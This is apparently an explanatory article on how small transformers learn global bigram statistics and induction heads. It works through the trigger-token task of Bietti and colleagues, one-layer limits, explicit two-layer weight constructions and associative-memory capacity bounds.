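# How transformers learn global bigrams and induction heads during training

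## Background: bigrams, attention and induction heads

Global bigrams and induction heads are two ways a transformer can predict the next token. Global bigrams are the probabilities of each possible next token given only the current one, measured over the whole training text. An induction head copies from earlier in the same sequence. If the current token has appeared before, the head raises the probability of the token that followed it there. Small transformers trained on data where both improve prediction learn the global bigrams quickly and the induction head slowly, and the two can then predict different tokens.

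### Next-token prediction and the bigram table

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or single characters) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The usual measure of its error is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 1.61 for a probability of 0.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training uses gradient descent, which computes how the average loss would change with each of the model's weights (the gradient) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

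The crudest useful predictor ignores everything except the current token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, build one by counting: they divide the number of times a pair of words occurs by the number of times its first word occurs. In their corpus of questions put to a restaurant information system, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" comes next in 608 of them, so the estimated probability of "to" after "want" is 0.66. Doing this for every pair gives a table. Here is one for an invented language with three tokens:

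| Current token | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

These bigrams are global in the sense that the best single guess after a is c in every sequence and at every position. No predictor that sees only the current token can do better on average than this table. The expected loss after a is about 0.80 when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, and any other prediction raises it. A uniform guess has an expected loss of 1.10.

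But some regularities hold only within one text. A novel may pair a first name with the same surname throughout, while other books pair it with different surnames. Suppose that in one sequence of the invented language, b always follows a, and the sequence so far is a b c a. The table still gives b a probability of 0.2, because it doesn't take earlier tokens into account. The pair a b is an in-context bigram. Predicting from information in the current sequence is called in-context learning. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) contrast it with in-weights learning, in which training stores the association in the model's weights.

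### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding. The models most relevant here also add a second vector that marks the token's position. This sum is the start of the residual stream, the running total of vectors at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it and adds a result, which stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector at a single position can therefore hold several things at once, such as the token's identity, its place in the sequence and information that an earlier layer copied from another position.

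Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for that pair. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total, and the head's output is the average of the values under those weights. For all positions together, *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the formula

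$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that the softmax has almost no gradient. In language models a mask also restricts each position to itself and the positions before it, since the later ones are what the model has to predict. One more matrix then maps the averaged value back into the residual stream.

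If four positions have scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.95 and the others get about 0.02 each. If all four scores are equal, each position gets a weight of 0.25, and the head outputs a plain average over the positions. An untrained head with random parameters is close to this second case, which strongly affects how training begins.

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head performs two separable operations. The queries and keys determine which position the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form.

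The feed-forward layer follows attention. It acts on each position separately and can use only what is already in the residual stream at that position. At the end, the unembedding takes the dot product of the final vector with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these scores, called logits, into the predicted probabilities.

A transformer can model global bigrams without attention. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, can at best approximate bigram log-probabilities. They find that even in larger models, this direct path often helps represent pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama" that general grammatical rules would not predict.

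In-context bigrams need attention, and a single attention layer is not enough. At the second *a* in *a b c a*, a first-layer head can score each earlier position only by its token and its place in the sequence. The position of *b* contains no information that *a* came just before it. The head could attend to the earlier *a*, but copying from there would yield *a* again. A one-layer model can instead attend to earlier tokens that tend to follow *a* in general and raise their probability. Elhage and colleagues found that such heads take up much of the capacity of their one-layer models. This works poorly in the example, because *c* also occurs earlier in the sequence and is globally more likely than *b* to follow *a*.

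Their one-layer models also made mistakes that reveal a limit of attention heads. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in". This happens because the head stores one relation between the earlier token and the current one, and another between the earlier token and the next one, but cannot store a relation among all three.

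### How an induction head completes a pattern

In a two-layer transformer, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. The table below follows the sequence a b c a through both layers, up to the model's prediction of the fifth token.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head writes there | Second-layer attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | nothing useful, since no token precedes it | low |
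| 2 | b | "a came before" | high |
| 3 | c | "b came before" | low |
| 4 | a | "c came before" | low |

The first-layer head is the previous-token head. Its queries and keys depend on position, not on the tokens present, so each position attends to the one before it. The head copies the previous token's identity and adds it to the current position's residual stream in altered form. Later layers need this alteration to tell the previous token from the current one. For example, if the sequence starts with "a b", position 2 now holds both "this is b" and "a came before".

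The second-layer head is the induction head. At position 4, its query encodes the current token, a. Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the query matches the key at position 2, which records that a came before. Most of the attention weight therefore falls on position 2. The value there encodes the token b, and the head's output raises the logit of b. Elhage and colleagues explain that "the key is computed from tokens shifted one token back". When the current token had not occurred before, the heads they examined attended to a special marker at the start of the text and contributed almost nothing.

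An ideal induction head applies the same procedure to any pair of tokens, and only has to recognise that two tokens are the same and copy one. A bigram table for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, by contrast, has 2.5 billion entries that each depend on the training data, and it can't predict pairs that never occurred in training.

Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads while reverse-engineering small transformers without feed-forward layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then defined these heads for models of any size in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). The heads appear abruptly early in the training of language models, and Olsson and colleagues argued that they may account for most in-context learning. They considered their evidence strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones.

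Their definition is based on a head's behaviour rather than its weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make the test strict. On ordinary text, a head could appear to pass by attending to words that are plausible continuations anyway, but a random sequence has no such words. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that real heads meet the two criteria to varying degrees, so whether a given head counts as an induction head depends partly on the threshold chosen.

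Later work on larger models supports the view that induction heads matter. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova disabled a small share of these heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern-recognition tasks fell by up to about 32%, to near chance.

### Three meanings of competition

Researchers often say that the two predictors compete. This can refer to at least three different claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

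One claim is that the model learns global bigrams sooner than it learns to copy from context. This would not be surprising even if neither ability affected the other, because a global bigram needs only a single association between a token and its successors, whereas an induction head is of little use until two attention heads and an output matrix work together.

A second claim is that one predictor slows the learning of the other by leaving it little to correct. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a token's logit equals the predicted probability minus the true one. In the sequence a b c a, where b is certain to come next, a model that has learned only the bigram table gives b a probability of 0.2, so the gradient on b's logit is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. If the table already gave b a probability of 0.9, the gradient would be −0.1, and the push towards building an induction head would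 be an eighth as strong at that point. The reverse can also happen, since a working induction head leaves the feed-forward layer little to learn from the same tokens. To establish that one predictor slows the other, an experimenter has to remove or alter one and see whether the other develops differently, because loss curves from a single training run can show which ability came first but not whether it held the other back.

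The third claim is about the final prediction. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so the two predictors' contributions to each logit add up. When they favour different tokens, the token with the larger total is more likely. In the invented language, the bigram table contributes ln 0.2 to the logit of b and ln 0.7 to the logit of c. If the induction head adds 1 to the logit of b, the final probabilities are about 0.40 for b and 0.52 for c, so the bigram table's preferred token is still more likely. If it adds 3, the probability of b rises to 0.83. The two tokens are equally likely when it adds ln 3.5, or about 1.25. A trained model can also avoid the conflict if its weights hold no global prediction for the tokens whose successors vary from one sequence to the next, but this requires those tokens to be the same in every sequence.

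(Elhage and colleagues use "outcompetes" for something else again. In their small models, induction heads seemed to take up places in the second layer that simpler heads could have filled.)

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied these questions together in one experiment. They trained two-layer transformers on generated sequences in which most tokens follow global bigrams, but a few have a successor that changes from sequence to sequence. They knew which kind of prediction each token required, so they could measure the loss on each kind separately. They also simplified the model until they could work out what each trained matrix should contain and measure how much of that content was present during training.

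## A synthetic task that needs both kinds of prediction

Bietti and colleagues generated their training sequences one character at a time from a modified bigram table. They estimated the table from tiny Shakespeare, a small file of text from the plays. The model's tokens are the 65 distinct characters in that file, which include the 52 upper- and lower-case letters, the space and some punctuation marks.

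### Generating a sequence

The procedure for one sequence has three steps.

1. Choose K trigger tokens. Fixed triggers are the same in every sequence, usually the K most frequent characters. For random triggers, draw K different characters afresh for each sequence, so that common characters become triggers more often than rare ones.
2. Draw an output token for each trigger. In most of the experiments all 65 characters are equally likely, and two triggers may share an output.
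3. Draw the first character according to how frequent each one is in Shakespeare. Then look at the current character. If it is a trigger, write its output token next. Otherwise, draw the next character from the global bigram probabilities. Stop at 256 characters.

In symbols, the probability that j comes after i in sequence n is

$$p_n(j\mid i)=\begin{cases}\pi_b(j\mid i) & \text{if } i \text{ is not a trigger}\\ 1 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j=o_k\\ 0 & \text{if } i=q_k \text{ and } j\neq o_k\end{cases}$$

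where $\pi_b$ is the global bigram table, and $q_k$ and $o_k$ are the k-th trigger and its output.

Suppose the fixed triggers are e and t, and their randomly drawn outputs for one sequence are g and m. That sequence might begin *h e g o t m e g a t m*. In the next sequence, the output drawn for e might be R, so *h e* would be followed by R.

| Current character | Next character | Global bigram table | Copying from the sequence |
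|---|---|---|---|
| h | e | true probabilities | no earlier h |
| e (trigger) | g | 1 in 65 | no earlier e |
| g | o | true probabilities | no earlier g |
| o | t | true probabilities | no earlier o |
| t (trigger) | m | 1 in 65 | no earlier t |
| m | e | true probabilities | no earlier m |
| e (trigger) | g | 1 in 65 | right |
| g | a | true probabilities | wrong, gives o |
| a | t | true probabilities | no earlier a |
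| t (trigger) | m | 1 in 65 | right |

Copying succeeds at the second e and the second t, where the table is useless. At the second g it fails, because g is an ordinary character and its successor varies. Nothing in the sequence itself marks e as a trigger and g as an ordinary character. (The rules even let a trigger draw itself as its output, with a probability of 1 in 65, and it then fills the rest of the sequence.)

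### The loss that each predictor can reach

With fixed triggers and uniform outputs, each of the 65 characters comes after e equally often over many sequences. If a bigram table gives character j a probability of $p_j$ there, its expected loss is

$$-\frac{1}{65}\sum_{j=1}^{65}\ln p_j \;\geq\; \ln 65\approx 4.17$$

with equality only when every $p_j$ is 1/65. No bigram table can do better than 4.17 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural), however long training lasts.

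Copying brings the loss to zero from the trigger's second occurrence onwards. Every predictor has a loss of 4.17 at the first occurrence, because nothing earlier in the sequence carries information about the output. If a trigger occurs 20 times in a sequence, perfect copying therefore has an average loss of 0.21 on that trigger's outputs. Bietti and colleagues leave out first occurrences when they report in-context accuracy, so a perfect score is possible.

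When triggers are random, the table's row for e has to cover both sequences in which e is a trigger and sequences in which it is not. If a tenth of all e's are triggers, the best row is a mixture of 90% the Shakespeare distribution for characters after e and 10% the uniform distribution. A character that never follows e in Shakespeare then has a probability of 0.1/65, or about 0.0015, so the loss is 6.5 nats whenever that character is the output, which is worse than a uniform guess.

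### How the task compares with real text

Bietti and colleagues measure how well the model learns global bigrams by its loss on predictions after ordinary characters, and how well it copies by its accuracy on repeated outputs. Each training step uses 512 new sequences, so the model cannot lower its loss by memorising them. Each sequence requires both kinds of prediction. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) instead uses an entirely new transition table for each sequence, so its models have no global bigrams to learn that could compete with copying.

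Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, justify the triggers by pointing to texts on a single theme, where pairs such as "neural network" or "Avada Kedavra" keep recurring. They argue that sequences drawn from a single global bigram table lack such consistent repeats, so no induction head develops. But their two examples fit the task only loosely. "Kedavra" follows "Avada" in every text that contains the phrase, so a global table could include that pair too. A surname in a novel is a closer match for the task's output tokens.

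Real pairs are also rarely deterministic. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) gives the example "Anna gives a book to". If Bob appears earlier in the text, "Bob" is a good prediction, but "the" is more common after "to". In the original task, a trigger never has an ordinary continuation like this within the same sequence. A later variant, in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024), adds one by sometimes replacing the output with a generic noise token.

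The global part of the task is also simple, because the next character depends on only one character, whereas real text has grammar and long phrases. The 65 characters have no meanings, so treating two different tokens as similar would not help a model, and copying always means an exact match. Bietti and colleagues expect that explaining language models will take more elaborate models, including ones that learn embeddings suited to their data.

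### One layer against two

In their first experiment, Bietti and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with one attention head per layer and vectors of length 128. They used three triggers and uniform outputs. With two layers, the model predicted over 99% of repeated outputs correctly for fixed triggers and 95% for random triggers. With one layer, accuracy was around 55%.

In-context accuracy counts only output tokens, so a model that copied after every repeated character would score 100% but make many mistakes on ordinary characters. With random triggers, a well-trained model has reason to copy less often, so the 95% accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the model copied badly.

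The one-layer model's 55% accuracy also needs explaining, since uniform guessing would be right 1.5% of the time. Bietti and colleagues did not analyse the model's errors, but the task's design suggests a partial strategy. Outputs are often characters that are rare in Shakespeare, and each appears as often as its trigger does. A head that averages over the whole sequence can therefore raise the probability of three characters that are unusually common in it, but averaging doesn't identify which one follows the current trigger. This strategy relies on differences in frequency. Bietti and colleagues show that in a simplified task with one trigger and equally frequent characters, plain averaging leaves the predictions close to chance at the trigger's second occurrence.

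A one-layer model lacks the link between a token and its predecessor, which the previous-token head supplies in a two-layer model. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that this is costly for long sequences. Their task is to output the token that came after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current one. If a one-layer transformer does this correctly on every sequence of length n, then

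$$h\,m\,p=\Omega(n)$$

where h is the number of heads, m the length of the vectors and p the number of bits of precision. The product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. Two layers can do the task with constant h and m, and with precision that grows only as the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the transformer into a way of sending a message. Alice holds k bits. Bob wants one of them, but Alice doesn't know which, and only she can send messages. She must send at least k bits to be sure Bob can recover the one he wants. They combine their data into one sequence, with Alice's bits in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark in front of the bit he wants and a 0 in front of each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0 and 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is *0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?*. The correct output at the end is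 the token after the earlier question mark, which is Bob's bit, 0.

In a single attention layer, the attention score and the value at each of Alice's positions depend only on her own bit, its position and the final question mark, all of which she knows, so she can compute her positions' contribution to each head's output without Bob. For each of the h heads, she sends Bob a weighted average of her values (m numbers) and the logarithm of their total weight (one number), all rounded to roughly p bits. Bob adds the contribution of his own positions and obtains the transformer's answer. The length of Alice's message is proportional to hmp and must be at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits. The argument fails if an earlier layer has a previous-token head, because the vector at each of Alice's positions would then include Bob's symbol from the position before.

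But the theorem can't explain the 55%. A single head with vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers already has hmp = 2,048, while the sequences have only 256 characters, and the bound contains an unspecified constant. The theorem also applies only to models that are right on every possible sequence, and a model could fail on some sequences and still score well above 55%.

Experiments that give each position information about the previous token without adding a layer are better evidence at realistic sizes. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, trained models of about 20 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on random sequences from a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. Within a sequence, each token always had the same successor. A standard one-layer model struggled to learn the pattern, but a two-layer model learned it perfectly. Xu and colleagues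 then changed the one-layer model so that each position's key was a learned mixture of its own key and the previous position's, with a similar mixture for the values. This model also learned the pattern perfectly, and did so faster than the two-layer model. The change adds only four parameters per head, so extra capacity is an unlikely explanation. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found that when they altered the keys in language models to make induction heads easy to form at any depth, one-layer models showed the improvement in in-context learning that they had previously lacked.

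In Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's variant of the trigger task, the input vector at each position is the sum of an embedding of the current token and a different embedding of the previous token. They prove that when the input includes the previous token in this way, one attention layer is enough to bring the loss as close to zero as desired. The head gives weight only to positions whose previous token is the current trigger, and it copies the tokens at those positions.

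### A two-layer solution

A two-layer model with one head per layer is enough, and Bietti and colleagues gave explicit weights for one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* extends the result to patterns of any length k. The model finds earlier places where the last k tokens occurred and predicts from what came next.

The transformer's first-layer head attends to the k previous positions with weights proportional to 3, 9, 27 and so on, increasing with distance. The unequal weights preserve the order of the tokens in the resulting average, which serves as the first summary. A feed-forward layer uses this average and the current token to compute a second summary, which covers the k tokens ending at the current position. The second-layer head compares the current position's second summary with the first summary at every earlier position and attends to the positions where they match. The output gives,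 for each token, the fraction of matches in which that token came next.

For k = 1, the first summary is the previous token and the second is the current token, which gives the usual previous-token and induction heads. Applied to the example sequence, this model would give g a probability of 1 after the third e. After a third g, it would give a probability of 1/2 to each of o and a, regardless of their frequencies in Shakespeare. The construction needs vectors of length 6S + 3 for a vocabulary of S tokens, or 393 for the 65 characters, whatever the value of k. The trained model used vectors of length 128, so the construction is not the smallest possible for this task. The existence of suitable weights also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find them.

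### What the second head attends to

Bietti and colleagues checked their trained two-layer models by plotting the attention weights on test sequences. In the first layer, the head always attended to the previous character, as a previous-token head should. The second-layer head's behavior depended on how they chose the triggers.

With fixed triggers, the head attended mainly to characters that followed earlier occurrences of those triggers. In the example, at the second e it would attend to the earlier g, but at the second g it would largely ignore the earlier o. Copying after g would not improve predictions, since the global table already predicts the next character there as well as possible. On the repeated random sequences that Olsson and colleagues use to identify induction heads, such a head should show the induction pattern only at its own triggers.

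With random triggers, the second head was active on every repeated character. Any character can be a trigger in some sequence, so the head has to be able to match them all. At the second g, it would retrieve o, and the rest of the model would then have to weigh o against the prediction from the global bigrams.

Both heads copy a character from the sequence, but the fixed-trigger head does so only for characters that were triggers during training. Bietti and colleagues took this as a sign that the attention layer contains a memory of its triggers. The model can store in its weights that e is a trigger, because this is true in every sequence, even though the output for e changes from one sequence to the next.

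## How weight matrices store token associations

To explain how weights can store triggers, Bietti and colleagues treat each trained matrix as an associative memory, which is a weighted sum of outer products. Each outer product links one input vector to one output vector.

### Looking up a stored pair

The outer product $vu^\top$ of two vectors of length d is a d × d matrix whose entry in row r and column c is $v_r u_c$. If u has length 1, multiplying the matrix by u gives v. Multiplying it by a vector at right angles to u gives zero. An associative memory adds up many of these products:

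$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j u_i^\top$$

The coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link from input i to output j. A lookup multiplies W by the input vector $u_i$ and takes the dot product of the result with a candidate output $v_j$. If the input vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and so are the output vectors, the score $v_j^\top W u_i$ is exactly $\alpha_{ij}$, because every other term in the sum is zero.

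In two dimensions, take the inputs $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0,1)$ and the outputs $v_1=(0.6,0.8)$ and $v_2=(0.8,-0.6)$. Storing the pairs 1→1 and 2→2 with a strength of 1 gives

$$W=v_1u_1^\top+v_2u_2^\top=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying W by $u_1$ returns $v_1$, which scores 1 against $v_1$ and 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 against $v_2$.

A transformer computes scores of this form in two places, attention and the unembedding.

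### Why random vectors work

In d dimensions, at most d vectors can all be at right angles to one another. The models trained on the trigger task use vectors of length 128 and sequences of 256 characters, so the position vectors alone exceed this limit. Random vectors can exceed it because they only need to be nearly at right angles, which introduces small errors.

Bietti and colleagues draw every embedding entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The squared length of a vector is then a sum of d squares that average 1/d each, so it is close to 1. The dot product of two different vectors is a sum of d products, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d². The sum therefore has variance 1/d and a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt d$, which is 0.088 for d = 128 and 0.01 for d = 10,000.

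The number of nearly orthogonal vectors that fit in d dimensions grows exponentially with d. *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti, 2023) uses random vectors to derive a lower bound on this number. In 128 dimensions, the bound guarantees about 2,980 vectors of length 1 with no overlap larger than 0.5.

How much do the small overlaps matter once a matrix holds many pairs? Here is a calculation for d = 128 and 65 pairs, one for each character, all stored with a strength of 1. The score of output j for input i is

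$$v_j^\top W u_i=\sum_{k=1}^{65}(v_j\cdot v_k)(u_k\cdot u_i)$$

For the correct output, j = i, the k = i term is the product of two squared lengths, which is about 1. The other 64 terms are each a product of two overlaps, typically 1/128 in size, and they largely cancel.

For a wrong output there is no such large term. The term with k = i is an overlap between two outputs times a squared length, so its spread is 0.088, and the same is true of the term with k = j. The remaining 63 terms have a combined spread of $\sqrt{63}/128\approx0.062$. Variances add, so the wrong score is about 0 with a spread of

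$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{128}+\frac{63}{128^2}}\approx 0.14$$

The right score varies too, by about 0.19, mainly because the vectors' lengths are not exactly 1. For a given input, the largest of the 64 wrong scores is typically about 0.3, so the right output nearly always has the highest score.

### The simplified transformer

Training an ordinary transformer changes every matrix and the embeddings the matrices act on. Bietti and colleagues kept most of these fixed so that each matrix they still trained has one identifiable function. Their simplified model has two attention layers with one head each, and a single linear feed-forward layer after the second attention layer.

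| Part | Treatment | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings $w_E$, position vectors $p_t$, output vectors $w_U$ | random, frozen | give each token and position a fixed direction |
| $W_Q^1$, $W_Q^2$ | set to the identity matrix | leave the queries unchanged |
| $W_V^1$, $W_O^1$, $W_V^2$ | random, frozen | turn a copied vector into a new one |
| $W_K^1$ | trained | match each position with the one before |
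| $W_K^2$ | trained | match a trigger with its earlier occurrence |
| $W_O^2$ | trained | turn a copied token into a prediction |
| $W_F$ | trained | hold the global bigrams |

Without separate query matrices, the attention score between a query vector $x_q$ and a key vector $x_k$ is $x_q^\top W_K x_k$, which is a lookup in an associative memory. The model is still nonlinear because the scores pass through a softmax and the second layer takes the first layer's output as input.

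Let $W_0$ be a frozen random matrix with independent normal entries of variance $1/d$, and let $u$ be a token's embedding. Each coordinate of $W_0u$ is a randomly weighted sum of $u$'s entries, so $W_0u$ looks like a freshly drawn random vector. Its length is close to that of $u$, and its overlap with $u$ is again about $1/\sqrt d$. Because the matrix never changes, the same token always receives the same new vector. Bietti and colleagues call this remapping, and it lets later layers distinguish "a came before" from "this is a".

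### Weights that solve the task

Bietti and colleagues wrote down values for the four trained matrices that solve the trigger task. (How closely training approaches them is an empirical matter, which their experiments address.) Write $w_1(k)=W_O^1W_V^1w_E(k)$ for the remapped embedding that the first head leaves behind when it copies token k. The attention part is

$$W_K^1=\sum_{t=2}^{T}p_t\,p_{t-1}^\top,\qquad W_K^2=\sum_{k\in Q}w_E(k)\,w_1(k)^\top,\qquad W_O^2=\sum_{k=1}^{N}w_U(k)\,\bigl(W_V^2w_E(k)\bigr)^\top$$

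where T is the length of the sequence, N the number of tokens, and Q the set of tokens that can be triggers. The feed-forward layer holds the logarithms of the global bigram probabilities:

$$W_F=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\pi_b(j\mid i)\;w_U(j)\,w_E(i)^\top$$

For sequences of 256 characters, $W_K^1$ contains 255 pairs and $W_O^2$ contains 65. $W_K^2$ contains one pair for each possible trigger, so it can have as few as K pairs when the triggers are fixed and up to 65 when they are random. $W_F$ has 4,225 coefficients. Each matrix has 128 × 128 = 16,384 entries.

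Suppose *a* is a trigger whose output in this sequence is *b*, and the model has read *c a b c a*. It should now predict *b*.

1. **Embedding.** Position 3 starts as $w_E(b)+p_3$ and position 5 as $w_E(a)+p_5$.
2. **$W_K^1$.** The query at position 3 contains $p_3$, which $W_K^1$ links to $p_2$. Position 2 therefore has a score of about 1, and the other positions have scores near 0. The token embeddings in the queries and keys match nothing in this matrix and add only noise.
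3. **$W_V^1$ and $W_O^1$.** The first head copies position 2 through the two frozen matrices and adds the result to position 3, which now contains $w_E(b)+p_3+w_1(a)$ and a remapped copy of $p_2$. In the same way, position 5 gains $w_1(c)$.
4. **$W_K^2$.** The query at position 5 contains $w_E(a)$, which $W_K^2$ links to $w_1(a)$. Only position 3 contains $w_1(a)$, so position 3 has the high score.
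5. **$W_V^2$ and $W_O^2$.** The second head copies the whole vector at position 3 through $W_V^2$. Of its four parts, $W_O^2$ has a link only for $W_V^2w_E(b)$, and it converts that part into the output vector $w_U(b)$.
6. **$W_F$.** The vector at position 5 still contains $w_E(a)$, so the feed-forward layer adds a's row of the bigram table, in logarithms.
7. **Unembedding.** The dot product with $w_U(b)$ collects the induction head's contribution and $\log\pi_b(b\mid a)$ into a single logit for b.

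Position 1 can attend only to itself, so with these exact weights it stores its own token as though it were the previous token. This is why the example starts with c. In *a b c a*, positions 1 and 2 would both contain $w_1(a)$, and the second head would split its attention between them.

The construction specifies which vectors to link but not how strongly, and a strength of 1 is too weak. In the first layer, a score of 1 against scores of 0 gives the previous position a weight of $e/(t+e-1)$ at position t, an expression that also appears in Wang and Sato's analysis. The weight is 0.58 at position 3 but only 0.01 at position 256. Raising it to 0.95 at position 256 would take a score of about 8.5. Bietti and colleagues note that multiplying $W_K^1$ and $W_K^2$ by a constant sharpens the attention. This also multiplies the noise by the same constant, so the vectors must still have enough dimensions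 to keep wrong scores well below right ones.

$W_O^2$ also needs a larger scale. If the induction head adds 1 to the logit of b and the other 64 logits are 0, the probability of b is 4%. For 99%, the head must add about 8.8. When the triggers are fixed, the larger scale also affects the logits at ordinary characters, because nothing in the formulas turns the head off there. $W_K^2$ has no pair for such a character, so every position scores about 0 and the head averages over the whole sequence. It then adds 8.8 times each character's share of the sequence to that character's logit, which is 0.88 for a character that makes up a tenth of the text.

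When the triggers are fixed, Bietti and colleagues leave the triggers' rows out of the sum for $W_F$. When any character can be a trigger, $W_F$ needs a row for every character, so the two predictions can still conflict.

$W_F$ contains logarithms, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model could never predict a pair that doesn't occur in the Shakespeare file, even if the induction head had found it in the sequence. Wang and Sato replace such zeros with a small positive threshold.

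The other difficulty is interference, which is severe at d = 128. In a uniform table, all 65 successors of every character are equally likely, so every coefficient is ln(1/65) = −4.17 and the 65 logits after any character should be equal. But each lookup also picks up the overlaps with 64 other large coefficients of the same sign. The resulting logits have a standard deviation of about 3.6, enough to make some characters many times likelier than others. Adding a constant to a row doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so setting every coefficient to zero gives the correct predictions without interference. More generally, other coefficients can reproduce any 65 × 65 table exactly, because 65 random vectors in 128 dimensions are linearly independent. The formula for $W_F$ is best read as the limit for very long vectors.

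### How many pairs fit

How much a matrix can store also depends on whether it is the plain sum of outer products or the best possible matrix. In the simplest case, n inputs are paired one-to-one with n outputs. *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026) illustrates this set-up with countries and their capitals. A pair counts as stored if the right output has the highest score.

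Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for random normal vectors there is a sharp threshold at

$$d^2=2\,n\ln n$$

If d² is larger than this by any fixed proportion, some matrix almost certainly stores all n pairs when n is large. If it is smaller, no matrix does. The factor d² is the number of entries in the matrix, and the logarithm comes from the competition among outputs. For large n, wrong scores have a spread of about $\sqrt n/d$, and the largest of n such scores is about $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ times as big. The pairs fit as long as this largest wrong score stays below 1. (With only 65 pairs in 128 dimensions, $\sqrt n/d$ would be 0.06, less than half the true spread, because the two single-overlap terms still dominate.)

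The plain sum, with every coefficient equal to 1, needs a larger matrix. Barnfield and colleagues proved that $d^2>8n\ln n$ is enough, and Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, reach the same constant with a heuristic argument about where the sum begins to fail. The 8 arises because the right scores fluctuate as much as the wrong ones. Each comparison between them therefore has a spread of $\sqrt{2n}/d$, and about n² comparisons must be correct, the worst of which is off by $\sqrt{8n\ln n}/d$. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the best matrix avoids this fluctuation by bringing nearly all the right scores to about the same level, just above the highest wrong score expected.

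For d = 128, the formulas give about 1,160 pairs for the best matrix and 350 for the plain sum. Both estimates are rough at this size, since the thresholds approach their limits slowly, and the trained matrices in Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments stored more than the limit predicts. Even so, $W_K^2$ and $W_O^2$ hold at most 65 pairs each, far below either estimate. $W_K^1$ holds the most, 255. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one-to-one storage needs vectors of length 1,040 with the best matrix and 2,080 with the plain sum.

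In other set-ups too, capacity is proportional to the number of weights. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for linear memories and for feed-forward networks with a hidden layer. They also showed that a one-layer transformer can store its facts in either the attention matrices or the feed-forward layer. Random embeddings help. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (2026) points out that strictly orthogonal embeddings don't allow the best capacity, which makes sense because there can be only d of them.

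Cabannes and colleagues arrived at a far smaller number, about d/ln d pairs, because their inputs share a handful of outputs. In the one-to-one case, the interference from an unrelated pair is the product of two overlaps, one between inputs and one between outputs, and its typical size is 1/d. If many inputs have the same output, the overlap between outputs is 1 for all of them, and the interference from each has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. With N inputs divided evenly among M outputs, N/M of them contribute to each wrong score, whose spread is $\sqrt{N/(Md)}$. For a fixed M, N can therefore grow only about as fast as d.

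Global bigrams are closer to this harder case, because many characters have the same common successors, such as e or the space. They also require a probability for every successor, not just the most likely one. This is not a problem with 65 characters and d = 128. But a table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries. A matrix with about a million weights may return the most likely successor of each token, but it cannot reproduce an arbitrary table of that size.

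### Common and rare tokens

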